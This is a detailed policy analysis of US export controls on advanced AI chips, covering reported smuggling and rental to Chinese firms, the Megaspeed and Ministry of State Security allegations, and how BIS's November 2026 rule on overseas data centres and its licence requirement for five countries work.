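Together, these three contracts cover about 53,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would have about the same combined TPP as 120,000 H100s. That is close to the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, if most of those were roughly comparable to the H100. The comparison is rough, partly because not all of the 15,000 chips in Japan were for Tencent and ByteDance's were still a plan. But the three contracts, which reporters happened to uncover, may have given Chinese companies nearly as much computing power as a year of smuggling.

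There is no comparable estimate of the total that Chinese companies rent, mainly because chip sales show who bought the hardware, not who used it or for how many hours. A data centre may rent the same chip to a Chinese company in March and an Australian one in April. Nvidia's accounts do not help much. In late 2025 the company began reporting sales by where the end user has its headquarters, rather than where it shipped the chips, according to Semafor, which argues that the change further obscures who is buying. A Malaysian cloud company that buys chips and rents them out would presumably still count as a Malaysian customer.

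The three contracts are therefore a minimum based on press reports, and the upper limit is unknown.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore appears often in these reports because many companies buy chips through offices there. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that contained Nvidia chips. In March, the prosecutors told a court that the transactions in the case came to about $390 million.

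One of the three is Li Ming, a Chinese national. According to *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), a summary of several US reports in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, prosecutors allege that Li bought servers from an American supplier and told it they were for his own company in Singapore. They say the servers went to Malaysia instead, and from there to a third destination not named in the charges. Li is out on bail. His lawyers declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal.

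The charge is fraud against the supplier, because Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Prosecutors have to prove that Li lied about who would use the servers, but they can do that without showing that the servers reached China. Even if Li is convicted, therefore, the $390 million cannot simply be added to the estimates of chips smuggled into China.

On 21 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal linked Li to a much larger company, Megaspeed. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Li was deeply involved in Megaspeed's business, took part in its major decisions and had a role in other companies that traded Nvidia chips. The charges name several companies, but not Megaspeed.

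### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and runs data centres in Southeast Asia. C4ADS puts its imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, and cites Bloomberg and The New York Times for the claim that it is the region's largest importer of such hardware. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server cost, that would be 115,000 to 150,000 chips, which is of the same order as the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

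Megaspeed's customers included Chinese companies. They used its chips through data centres outside China, according to 陳 (2026), *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. How much of Megaspeed's capacity they used is not public. Renting them chips that stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia was probably lawful until November 2026.

US officials suspect that it did more. They suspect, for example, that some of its chips went on to China, which is why it was the main target of the action that, as Caputo and Curi reported, the Commerce Department allegedly delayed.

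Megaspeed's ownership also matters. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, selling it advanced chips without a licence after October 2023 would have broken the rules even if no chip ever left Malaysia. A Chinese shareholder alone would not be enough. C4ADS traced a "web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China, which does not establish that the parent was headquartered there.

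Nvidia defended its customer Megaspeed in October 2025, telling The New York Times that it had looked into the matter, had found no reason to believe that chips had been diverted, and had visited several Megaspeed sites. It described the company as "a small commercial cloud", which is hard to reconcile with $4.6 billion of imports. A visit can confirm only that chips are in the building that day, so it cannot rule out the kind of scheme that The Information described in the DeepSeek case, although nobody has shown that Megaspeed used one.

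The public record therefore establishes only that Megaspeed bought a great many chips and served Chinese customers. The Singapore charges do not name the company, and the claim that it diverted chips rests on officials' suspicions and unnamed sources.

#### Alice Huang and Jensen Huang

The suspicions about Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026 because of one of its former executives, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. 陳 describes her as the company's founder, and The Hitavada as a managing director. US officials allege that she worked with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, to spy on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive at the time. Moon (2026) reports in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* that, according to the officials, the two had a romantic relationship.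 China called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication". Alice Huang had not replied to The New York Times's request for comment when it published its report on the MSS.

Jensen Huang resigned that month after press reports about the relationship. The allegations bear on chip controls because Nvidia's chief executive would know which customers were to receive scarce chips and what the company was telling the US government, information an intelligence service would value. As these accounts relay it, the allegation is that the MSS used her to collect intelligence on him, not that she influenced his lobbying for H200 sales or that he helped Megaspeed divert chips.

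#### The report on defence contractors

On 20 November 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into the funding of companies linked to Alice Huang's family. The newspaper reviewed corporate filings and used a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, according to a Press Trust of India account in Nagaland Post, *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026). The newspaper found that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had passed through companies associated with her family or business associates. The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. The newspaper also found extensive links between the family's companies and state-owned contractors that supply the Chinese military.

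The $3.6 billion covers many kinds of technology projects, and the account gives no figure for Nvidia hardware, so the total does not measure spending on smuggled chips. Most of the links to defence contractors were indirect, and the newspaper said the research did not establish whether the military had used computing power from the data centres. Other reporters can check the corporate filings, but they cannot check Strider's analysis while it remains confidential.

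This gap in the evidence is serious for the export controls. Business ties between a data centre's owner and a defence contractor fall well short of proof that a supplier knew of military use, which BIS's 2025 guidance on training required. An investigator would need to know who had accounts at the data centre and what they ran there.

### The campaign by the Ministry of State Security

The next day, Saturday 21 November, The New York Times published a report by Chris Buckley and Julian Barnes on the MSS itself. BIS had released its remote-access rule on 16 November, and it had been in force since the 19th, so the rule was not a response to the report. Some of the newspaper's sources were American, so parts of the US government may have known about the campaign earlier, but this would not show that the campaign influenced the rule.

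The MSS runs spies abroad and hunts foreign spies in China. It has long concentrated on threats to Communist Party rule, according to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the report. Chips have also been a priority for at least two years, according to Buckley and Barnes. Chen Yixin, who became minister in late 2022, set up a working group that reports directly to him. The group's tasks, Nagaland Post reports, are to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips, including by smuggling them into the country, and to gather intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

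The intelligence work may matter as much as the smuggling. Knowing which distributors ask buyers few questions, or which suppliers have unsold stock, makes chips easier to find. Information about the industry's machines and materials could also help Chinese manufacturers find foreign suppliers or copy their products. The published accounts do not say whether the ministry has used what it learned in any of these ways.

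Alex Joske, an Australian specialist on Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told the *NYT* that the MSS tends to use front organisations and researchers to learn about foreign AI technology, according to an account of the report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The ministry is also willing to use people as sources without telling them whom they are working for. If the chip campaign works in the same way, some people in a smuggling network might believe they are dealing with an ordinary business, and a prosecutor could convict them all without discovering the ministry's involvement.

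#### The "counter-blockade" in public

According to the report, the working group's mission is to support a "counter-blockade" against Western export restrictions. The ministry's methods are secret, but Chen has written publicly about this aim for years. His *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* reviewed the ten years since Xi Jinping introduced that security doctrine in 2014, and called for more technological self-reliance and better tools against foreign sanctions. In 2025, Anadolu Ajansı reports, he wrote in a party publication that some countries were trying by every means to strangle China in critical technologies, and that competition between the great powers had reached something like hand-to-hand fighting.

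He returned to the subject in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. The party generally treats its articles as political guidelines, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Chen called for a deeper "counter-blockade" struggle, progress in AI research and industry, and breakthroughs in key technologies. 陳 quotes him as saying that China cannot get these technologies by asking, buying or begging.

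Xi has used that phrase since at least 2018, usually to argue that China must develop the technologies itself. In that light, the *Qiushi* article reads as a call for domestic research, and the passages quoted in news accounts don't mention smuggling. The article supports the report's claim that the ministry regards Western restrictions as its business, but it isn't evidence for the more serious claim that ministry officers help companies evade them.

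In September 2026 Chen published another article, on six risks of AI, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it much faster to find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also complained that certain countries used entity lists and technology controls, in the name of national security, to keep others from obtaining advanced equipment. His argument partly mirrors BIS's argument for its controls, which also cites AI's use in cyber-espionage. If Chen believes that American models endanger Chinese networks, he has his own reason to want more computing power in China.

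#### The commission above the ministry

The report describes a wider effort, of which the MSS is only one part, and links it to Xi's drive for self-reliance. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi created in 2023, coordinates ministries, companies and research institutes. It ranks above the ministries, and its head, Ding Xuexiang, is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the party. The commission's budget and plans are not public.

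On a tour of energy and computing facilities in and around Beijing in May 2026, Ding called computing power an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to the state news agency Xinhua. His role suggests that the party leadership oversees technology policy closely, but it doesn't show whether he or the commission approved particular smuggling operations.

#### How good the evidence is

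Buckley and Barnes rely on unnamed current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. Because the officials come from several countries, it is less likely that a single government planted the story. The report also fits what Chen has said publicly about his ministry's priorities.

The sources are probably less independent than their number suggests. Allied intelligence services share information, so an official in Europe and another in Asia may both be repeating something they learned from Washington. Some of the officials may also favour stricter controls, which senior US officials were arguing about when the report appeared. The account may still be true, but readers cannot examine any documents or intercepted messages the officials relied on. The articles by Nagaland Post, Anadolu Ajansı and 陳 add no confirmation, since all three retell the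 same report.

China's denial is not very informative either. It called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication", but in the accounts this refers to the allegations about Alice Huang, and they do not quote a detailed Chinese answer about the working group.

It is therefore credible but unproven that a campaign exists, and its effect is unknown. Accounts of the report do not include the number of chips that Chinese companies obtained through the MSS or identify any shipment that it arranged. Nor do they show that the ministry's working group directed Megaspeed, although the report discusses the company and US officials accuse Alice Huang of working with the ministry. The Operation Gatekeeper network allegedly moved its chips for profit, and such networks might have supplied about as many without official help. Estimates of smuggling, including Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 chips, therefore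 do not measure what the MSS achieved.

The report is also mainly about getting chips into China, which US law already forbade without a licence, whereas the November 2026 rule covers chips that stay abroad. If the report is accurate, it is a stronger argument for more inspectors and investigators than for requiring licences to rent chips, though a ministry that loses access to either smuggled or rented chips may well put more effort into getting the other.

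## What the November 2026 rule requires of overseas data centres

BIS dealt with rented chips by adding a new section, § 744.24, to the EAR. The section requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100s, but it does not forbid renting chips to those companies. Below that amount, a data centre can still serve ordinary commercial customers from China without a licence under this section.

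### When a supplier needs a licence

A company needs a licence under § 744.24 when all of these conditions hold:

- The company exports, reexports or transfers in-country an advanced chip, a computer that contains one, or related software or technology.
- It has "knowledge" that the item is for a data centre serving companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
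- The data centre will give those companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.
- The work is something other than a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that picks products or videos to show a user.

The section covers the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" entries, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS left out 3A090.c, the entry for HBM, but this makes little difference because data centres rent out finished processors with the memory already inside. The section also excludes chips below the 3A090 limits, such as the H20, so it does not limit how many of them a data centre abroad may rent out.

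The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 per cent. BIS does not allow this exemption, called *de minimis*, for chips bound for the data centres in question. Chips usually account for most of the cost of an AI server, so few servers would have qualified anyway. But the rule also prevents a manufacturer from claiming the exemption for a complete prefabricated data centre on the grounds that the US chips are a minor part of a product that includes its own building, cooling and power supply.

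"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS applies the test at the time of each transaction, so the duty to get a licence can fall on different companies at different times. Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 H100s to rent to a company in Shanghai. The destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement when chips go to a Japanese company in Japan, so the seller could previously have shipped them without a licence. Now the seller needs one if it knows about the Shanghai contract.

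If the cloud company instead buys the chips for Japanese customers and signs the Shanghai contract a year later, the seller has done nothing wrong. The cloud company needs the licence, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. If it sells the chips to another operator, which then signs the contract, that operator needs the licence.

The requirement also applies to American cloud companies, so one with a data centre in Tokyo needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers there, just as a Japanese company does. BIS did exempt companies headquartered in the United States from another part of the rule, the new licence requirement for five countries, if the supplier files reports.

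### Which customers count

BIS has applied the same headquarters test to chip buyers since 17 November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The test depends on where the company is headquartered, not where its staff work, so a German carmaker does not count as a Chinese customer just because an engineer logs in to its account from Shanghai.

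The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a Dubai reseller if it knows the reseller will pass the capacity on to Tencent. The word "for" also appears to cover a contractor outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company. BIS is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, so a Chinese company that uses rented chips only to answer its customers' questions is not exempt.

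It is less clear whether a data centre has to add its Chinese customers together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would come close to it alone, so a cautious operator would add them up.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

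To apply the threshold, an operator adds up the TPP of the chips that its Chinese customers can use. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so a newer chip uses up more of the allowance than an older one:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 B200s

The 758th H100 takes the total just over the limit. Nvidia's customers usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so in practice an operator can rent out up to 94 full servers.

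| Chip | TPP of each | Most chips a site can rent out without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100, H800 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in racks of 72. Four such racks of Blackwell chips stay under the threshold, but five exceed it.

The three large rental contracts that reporters have described are all far above this threshold. If the chips are B200s, INF Tech's 2,300 in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, Tencent's share of the 15,000 in Japan is as much as 45 times, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia are 108 times.

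The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed small buyers 26.9 million TPP a year but excluded companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it applies to renting, and Chinese companies may use all of it.

BIS refers to a "significant volume" of computing power, but TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it can use them. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold with 336,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 H100s for a year stays within it despite using 6.1 million chip-hours, eighteen times as many.

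### What a company could train below the threshold

DeepSeek's V3 is a useful yardstick because the company published how much computing its training took: 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the run took about 57 days. On the largest group of chips that a data centre can now rent out without a licence, it would take:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 757 chips ≈ 3,683 hours ≈ 153 days

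A Chinese company could therefore repeat the run at a single site in about five months without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24. That estimate leaves out the failed attempts and smaller experiments that come before a final run, which DeepSeek did not count either. But developers have found more efficient training methods since 2024, so a model as good as V3 should now take less time to train.

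However, V3 is two years old, and the largest models of 2026 take far more computing, though the leading American developers do not publish figures. A reasonable guess for a frontier training run in 2026 is 10²⁷ operations, ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 10²⁶. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

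| Training run | Time at one site just under the threshold | Such sites needed to finish in five months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5 months | 1 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | About 25 |
| 10²⁷ operations (assumed 2026 frontier run) | 106 years | About 250 |

These times could be much shorter at lower precision. Because TPP accounts for bit length, the threshold allows twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16. On chips that also handle 4-bit numbers at full rate, such as the B200, it allows four times as many. A developer that did nearly all its training at 4 bits could in principle cut 106 years to about 26. That is still far too long for a commercial model, but each advance in low-precision training effectively loosens the threshold BIS set.

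The threshold is thus far too low to allow a frontier training run at one unlicensed site, but such a site could still run a finished model. A trillion-parameter model fits on thirteen H100s, so 757 of them could hold 58 copies, each serving many users at once.

### Splitting the work between sites

BIS counts "linked data centers" together to make it harder for a Chinese company to get round the threshold by renting a little under 12,000,000 TPP in each of many places. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka needs a licence if the two sites are linked, because their combined total of about 12.7 million TPP is over the threshold, but not if they are separate. Morrison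 Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

How much this limits a customer depends on the job. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same model and must share their adjustments to its parameters after every batch, often every few seconds. Sites that did this over a fast permanent connection would look very much like a single site.

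Researchers have also developed methods that need far less communication between sites, because each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are averaged. A Chinese company could rent from 25 unrelated cloud providers and combine the copies itself, so that no provider shared resources or balanced workloads with any other. It is uncertain whether BIS would call those sites linked. Each provider might also know nothing about the other 24, and without that knowledge it would not need a licence. Coordinating so many sites would be slow and prone to failure, and nobody has publicly shown that it works for a frontier model on this scale, but it is now conceivable for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

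Many other jobs need little communication between sites. A company can put a copy of a finished model at each site and send each user's question to whichever site is free. It can test fifty small variants of a model at fifty sites. It can also have many copies of a model attempt mathematics or programming problems and collect the successful answers as training data, an increasingly important part of AI development. A Chinese company can spread all of this across unlinked sites, each below the threshold, and § 744.24 does not appear to cap the company's total across them.

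The rule is therefore strongest against a single large training run and weakest against everyday use of finished models, though BIS gives both uses as reasons for the control. Morrison Foerster thinks companies should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, among other points, and BIS may change either after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

### How BIS will decide on applications

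BIS will consider each application case by case, with no presumption for or against. This treats renting more leniently than some purchases. In its January 2026 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, including those located outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore that wanted to buy 1,000 H200s could expect a refusal, while a Japanese company that wanted to rent 1,000 H200s to that subsidiary would now get a case-by-case review.

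This makes some sense, because the owner of rented chips can cut off a customer, and the US government can press the owner to do so, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep using them whatever Washington decides. But an operator planning a data centre cannot tell from the words "case by case" what would persuade BIS to approve it. The January rule gave exporters of H200s a list of conditions, such as the independent laboratory test. BIS could attach similar conditions to data centre licences, or refuse nearly all of them, without changing the review policy.

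### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it considers they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on choosing the next video for each user, and Alibaba, which ranks products for shoppers. Both companies also develop large language models.

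A data centre could lawfully supply 10,000 B200s for a Chinese company's recommender without a licence, and the company could start training a language model on the same chips the following week. The operator would then need a licence if the chips used for training exceeded the threshold, but someone would first have to notice the change of use.

Many large customers rent whole servers and install their own software, so the operator sees electricity use and network traffic but not the model or its data. These measurements cannot reliably distinguish a language model from a recommender. Training a language model keeps chips busy for weeks in a regular pattern, while a recommender's load tends to rise and fall with the number of people online. But companies also train their recommenders, and some now build them from the same kind of neural network as a language model. The operator could also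 ask the customer, who has an obvious reason to claim an exempt use.

This makes the exemption the easiest part of the section to abuse. BIS could reduce the risk by requiring customers to certify what they run or operators to keep records of it, but certificates only help if someone checks them.

### Data centres that already served Chinese companies

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS states the recommender exemption immediately after stating this deadline, which suggests that existing recommender services may continue without a licence. The rule also gives certain shipments already in transit a separate 30-day grace period.

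An operator must obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one. Nvidia has described a process of more than six months for its H200 licences. If BIS takes as long over data centres, an operator that applied on the first day would still be waiting when the 90 days end in February, and would have to decide whether to disconnect a paying customer.

The penalty is also unusual. BIS says an operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which amounts to a threat to cut off its supply of chips. BIS probably chose this wording because an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. BIS can readily require a licence for a new shipment or a new use, but it has less legal authority over an existing arrangement that continues unchanged.

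The threat should still work on a company that plans to expand, since it will need newer chips within a few years. It matters much less to a company whose only business is leasing one building to one Chinese customer. That operator could run its existing chips until they wore out, although Commerce could put it on the Entity List, which would make spare parts hard to buy.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

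In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. The question is whether a supplier already needed a licence for chips that a non-Chinese company bought to rent to a Chinese one.

Based on the 2023 headquarters requirement, BIS could reasonably argue that ByteDance is the real end user of a Malaysian company's servers if ByteDance chooses them, pays for them in advance and has exclusive use of them for their whole working life. The Malaysian company would hold the title, but it would be an owner mainly on paper.

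In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, Wiley takes BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing to mean that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS's May 2025 guidance on training covered only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a cloud company that read it could also fairly have concluded that training an ordinary chatbot was allowed.

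The threshold also poses a difficulty for BIS. If a Chinese tenant counts as the end user of the chips it rents, the 2023 requirement should apply from the first chip, yet § 744.24 lets a data centre rent out 757 H100s without a licence. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but an extension would hardly have been necessary if those controls already covered these rentals. BIS could answer that the old rules covered only tenants with near-total control of the hardware and that the new section covers the rest. That position is coherent, but it would make the legality of each earlier deal depend on its contract.

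Exporters had another reason to be confused. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that the 2023 headquarters requirement began in one section of the EAR and that the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a company could have thought the headquarters requirement no longer applied either. On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS published its clarification that the requirement remained in force.

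In the same guidance, BIS said that genuine data centre operators already using advanced chips did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Hogan Lovells adds that this covered data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so without this reprieve, an operator that discovered an export violation in an old shipment might have had to switch off its servers. But BIS did not declare the past shipments lawful, and it pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig thinks this may signal closer attention to enforcement.

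Before February, an operator with a large Chinese customer must therefore apply for a licence, end the contract, or risk its future supply of chips. Applying means describing the arrangement to the licensing agency, which may regard the arrangement as a past violation.

On the available evidence, Wiley's reading is stronger for ordinary cloud services, where many customers share a data centre and none controls the hardware, but weaker where a company filled a data centre with chips it bought on one Chinese customer's instructions. The largest contracts reported in the press may be closer to the second case, but the reports do not give enough of the terms to be sure.

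### Why BIS controls the chips and not the rental

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals directly. Under its existing powers, BIS controls what the chips are used for. Wiley thinks this "materially narrows" the older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The control follows the chip, so it also binds foreign cloud companies. Nearly all advanced AI chips are subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, whoever owns them. If BIS had only forbidden American cloud companies to serve large Chinese customers, the business would have moved to competitors in Malaysia or Japan. BIS can also punish a foreign company without taking it to court, because every operator depends on continued chip deliveries.

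The control works best when something moves or changes, and is weaker on chips already in use. It also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, although *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the licence requirement as covering "any data centre, anywhere". Exports, reexports and in-country transfers all involve a foreign country, so moving a server from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Texas is none of these. Read literally, § 744.24 would let that data centre rent 10,000 B200s to a Chinese company, while the same arrangement in Tokyo would need a licence.

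That may not trouble BIS much, since the US government can watch and stop a data centre on its own territory far more easily than one in Japan. Still, it is a strange result for a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power, and a law that directly addressed renting could avoid it.

### What a data centre can know about its customers

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies. The licence test itself requires less information. If Tencent owns a tenth of a Californian software company, that stake alone does not make the company Chinese under the test, but an operator must know about it before judging where the company's ultimate parent is.

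Identifying the owner is easy for the biggest customers, since cloud companies already know who owns Alibaba Cloud. The threshold also means that operators don't have to investigate every small account. Renting 757 H100s for a year would come to about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of training V3. It is reasonable to expect an operator to know who is behind a customer that spends that much.

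Customers who hide their ownership are difficult to identify. Some jurisdictions do not publish who owns the companies registered there. A Chinese company could also rent through eight shell companies, each taking 100 chips, so that none looked large enough to investigate. Even professional investigators struggle with such structures, as C4ADS did with Megaspeed's, so a sales department in Kuala Lumpur with a week to sign a contract is unlikely to do better.

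BIS has made similar demands before. Its January rule requires Chinese buyers of H200s to vet their own customers so that unauthorised parties, particularly those on US prohibited lists or tied to foreign militaries, cannot use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Checking a name against a published list takes seconds, but establishing where a privately held company's ultimate parent is headquartered can take weeks, and the answer may change if the company is sold or moves its head office.

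Operators also have a commercial reason not to search thoroughly, because one that finds a customer has a Chinese parent may lose that customer or wait months for a licence. The broad definition of knowledge is meant to counter this by treating an operator that deliberately avoids asking as if it knew. To use it, however, investigators would have to show that the operator saw warning signs, such as a new company with no employees, prepayment by an unrelated firm, or administrators who always log in from China. Operators hold most of those records. The chip seller is further removed from the tenants and often has little evidence of who they will be except the operator's written assurance.

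## New licences for five countries and new checks on chip factories

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company. This requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are, whereas the control on rented chips depends on what the supplier knows about them. BIS used the same rule to tighten its checks on the factories that make advanced chips and to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

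### A licence that depends on the destination

BIS says it requires the licences because the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so a supplier needs a licence to ship a server from Taiwan to Malaysia, and a Malaysian company needs one to sell a used server to another Malaysian company. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for data centres does not apply to this requirement, so even a university that orders eight H100s may have to wait for a licence.

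BIS will consider applications case by case, taking US national security into account, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026). The requirement is therefore not an embargo, as Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, although the summary at the top of *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (C-Level Folha, 2026) implied that it was.

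The main advantage for BIS is that the licence requirement applies whatever the seller knows. DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly inspected "phantom" data centres before the servers went on to China. Previously, a seller who believed such a data centre was real could ship to it without a licence. Now BIS sees the order first. The same documents may deceive its officials too, but unlike a server maker, they can compare applications and ask the intelligence agencies about the buyer.

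The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This could happen quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or public comment, as it did in November with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Chips ordered this year for a data centre in the Philippines or India could therefore need a licence by the time they ship.

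### The exemption for American companies

No licence is needed under this part of the rule if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. But the supplier must report the transactions to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster. Queiroz writes that the reports are monthly and list the equipment, its computing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the deal.

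Suppose a US cloud company and a Malaysian operator each want to install 5,000 B200s in the same building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Both plan to serve customers in Malaysia and Australia.

| | US cloud company | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in the chips | No licence; the supplier reports monthly | Licence needed |
| Later selling them to a Malaysian company | Licence needed | Licence needed |
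| Later selling them to a US company | No licence; the seller reports | No licence; the seller reports |
| Renting more than 333 of them to Chinese companies | Data-centre licence needed | Data-centre licence needed |

The difference is mostly time. If BIS took six months over the Malaysian operator's application, about as long as Nvidia says its H200 licences took, the American company could already be renting out its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, probably a low price for a B200, 5,000 fully rented chips would earn about $44 million in those six months. The Malaysian operator would also find it harder to borrow money for a building whose chips might never arrive. A Japanese or German cloud company in Johor would have the same problem.

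Whether the exemption applies is less clear when a Malaysian company owns the chips and rents all of them to an American one. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The owner is the consignee, the party that receives the goods, but BIS and its critics already disagree about whether the tenant was the end user in past rentals to Chinese companies. If BIS argues that a Chinese tenant with full control of the hardware is the end user, an American tenant in the same position should be one too, and the exemption should apply.

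There is a reasonable case for treating American companies differently, because BIS can inspect their records and prosecute their managers, which is much harder with a company in Kuala Lumpur. But American buyers can also be smugglers, and a Texas firm pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper. A smuggler who sets up a company with a genuine-looking head office in Texas might now send chips to Malaysia with only a monthly report, while an established Malaysian telecoms company has to apply for a licence.

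The exemption also favours American business, whether or not BIS intended this. BIS says in its press release that the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes. Lucas reports that Brazil's software industry association, ABES, complained the day after the release that the rule could raise costs and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones. Brazilian universities and research centres will also face extra procedures. The Brazilian government plans to spend about R$1 billion (roughly $170 million) on a supercomputer that may need thousands of AI chips. It could now need US permission to receive them, Queiroz notes, while an American company building a data centre nearby would not.

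### Why these five countries

Among the countries with good figures, Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and November 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion, of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) puts the number of approved projects at 117. Such investment totals often include money that companies have promised but not yet spent, and some of the projects belong to American companies that are exempt.

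Malaysia's data centre boom was already in trouble before BIS released the rule. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for new data centres there were on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 13 November 2026). Investors were also asking whether the projects would be profitable. According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), projects that depend on Chinese demand are the most exposed to the new controls. Their operators may need two licences, one to bring in the chips and another to rent them out.

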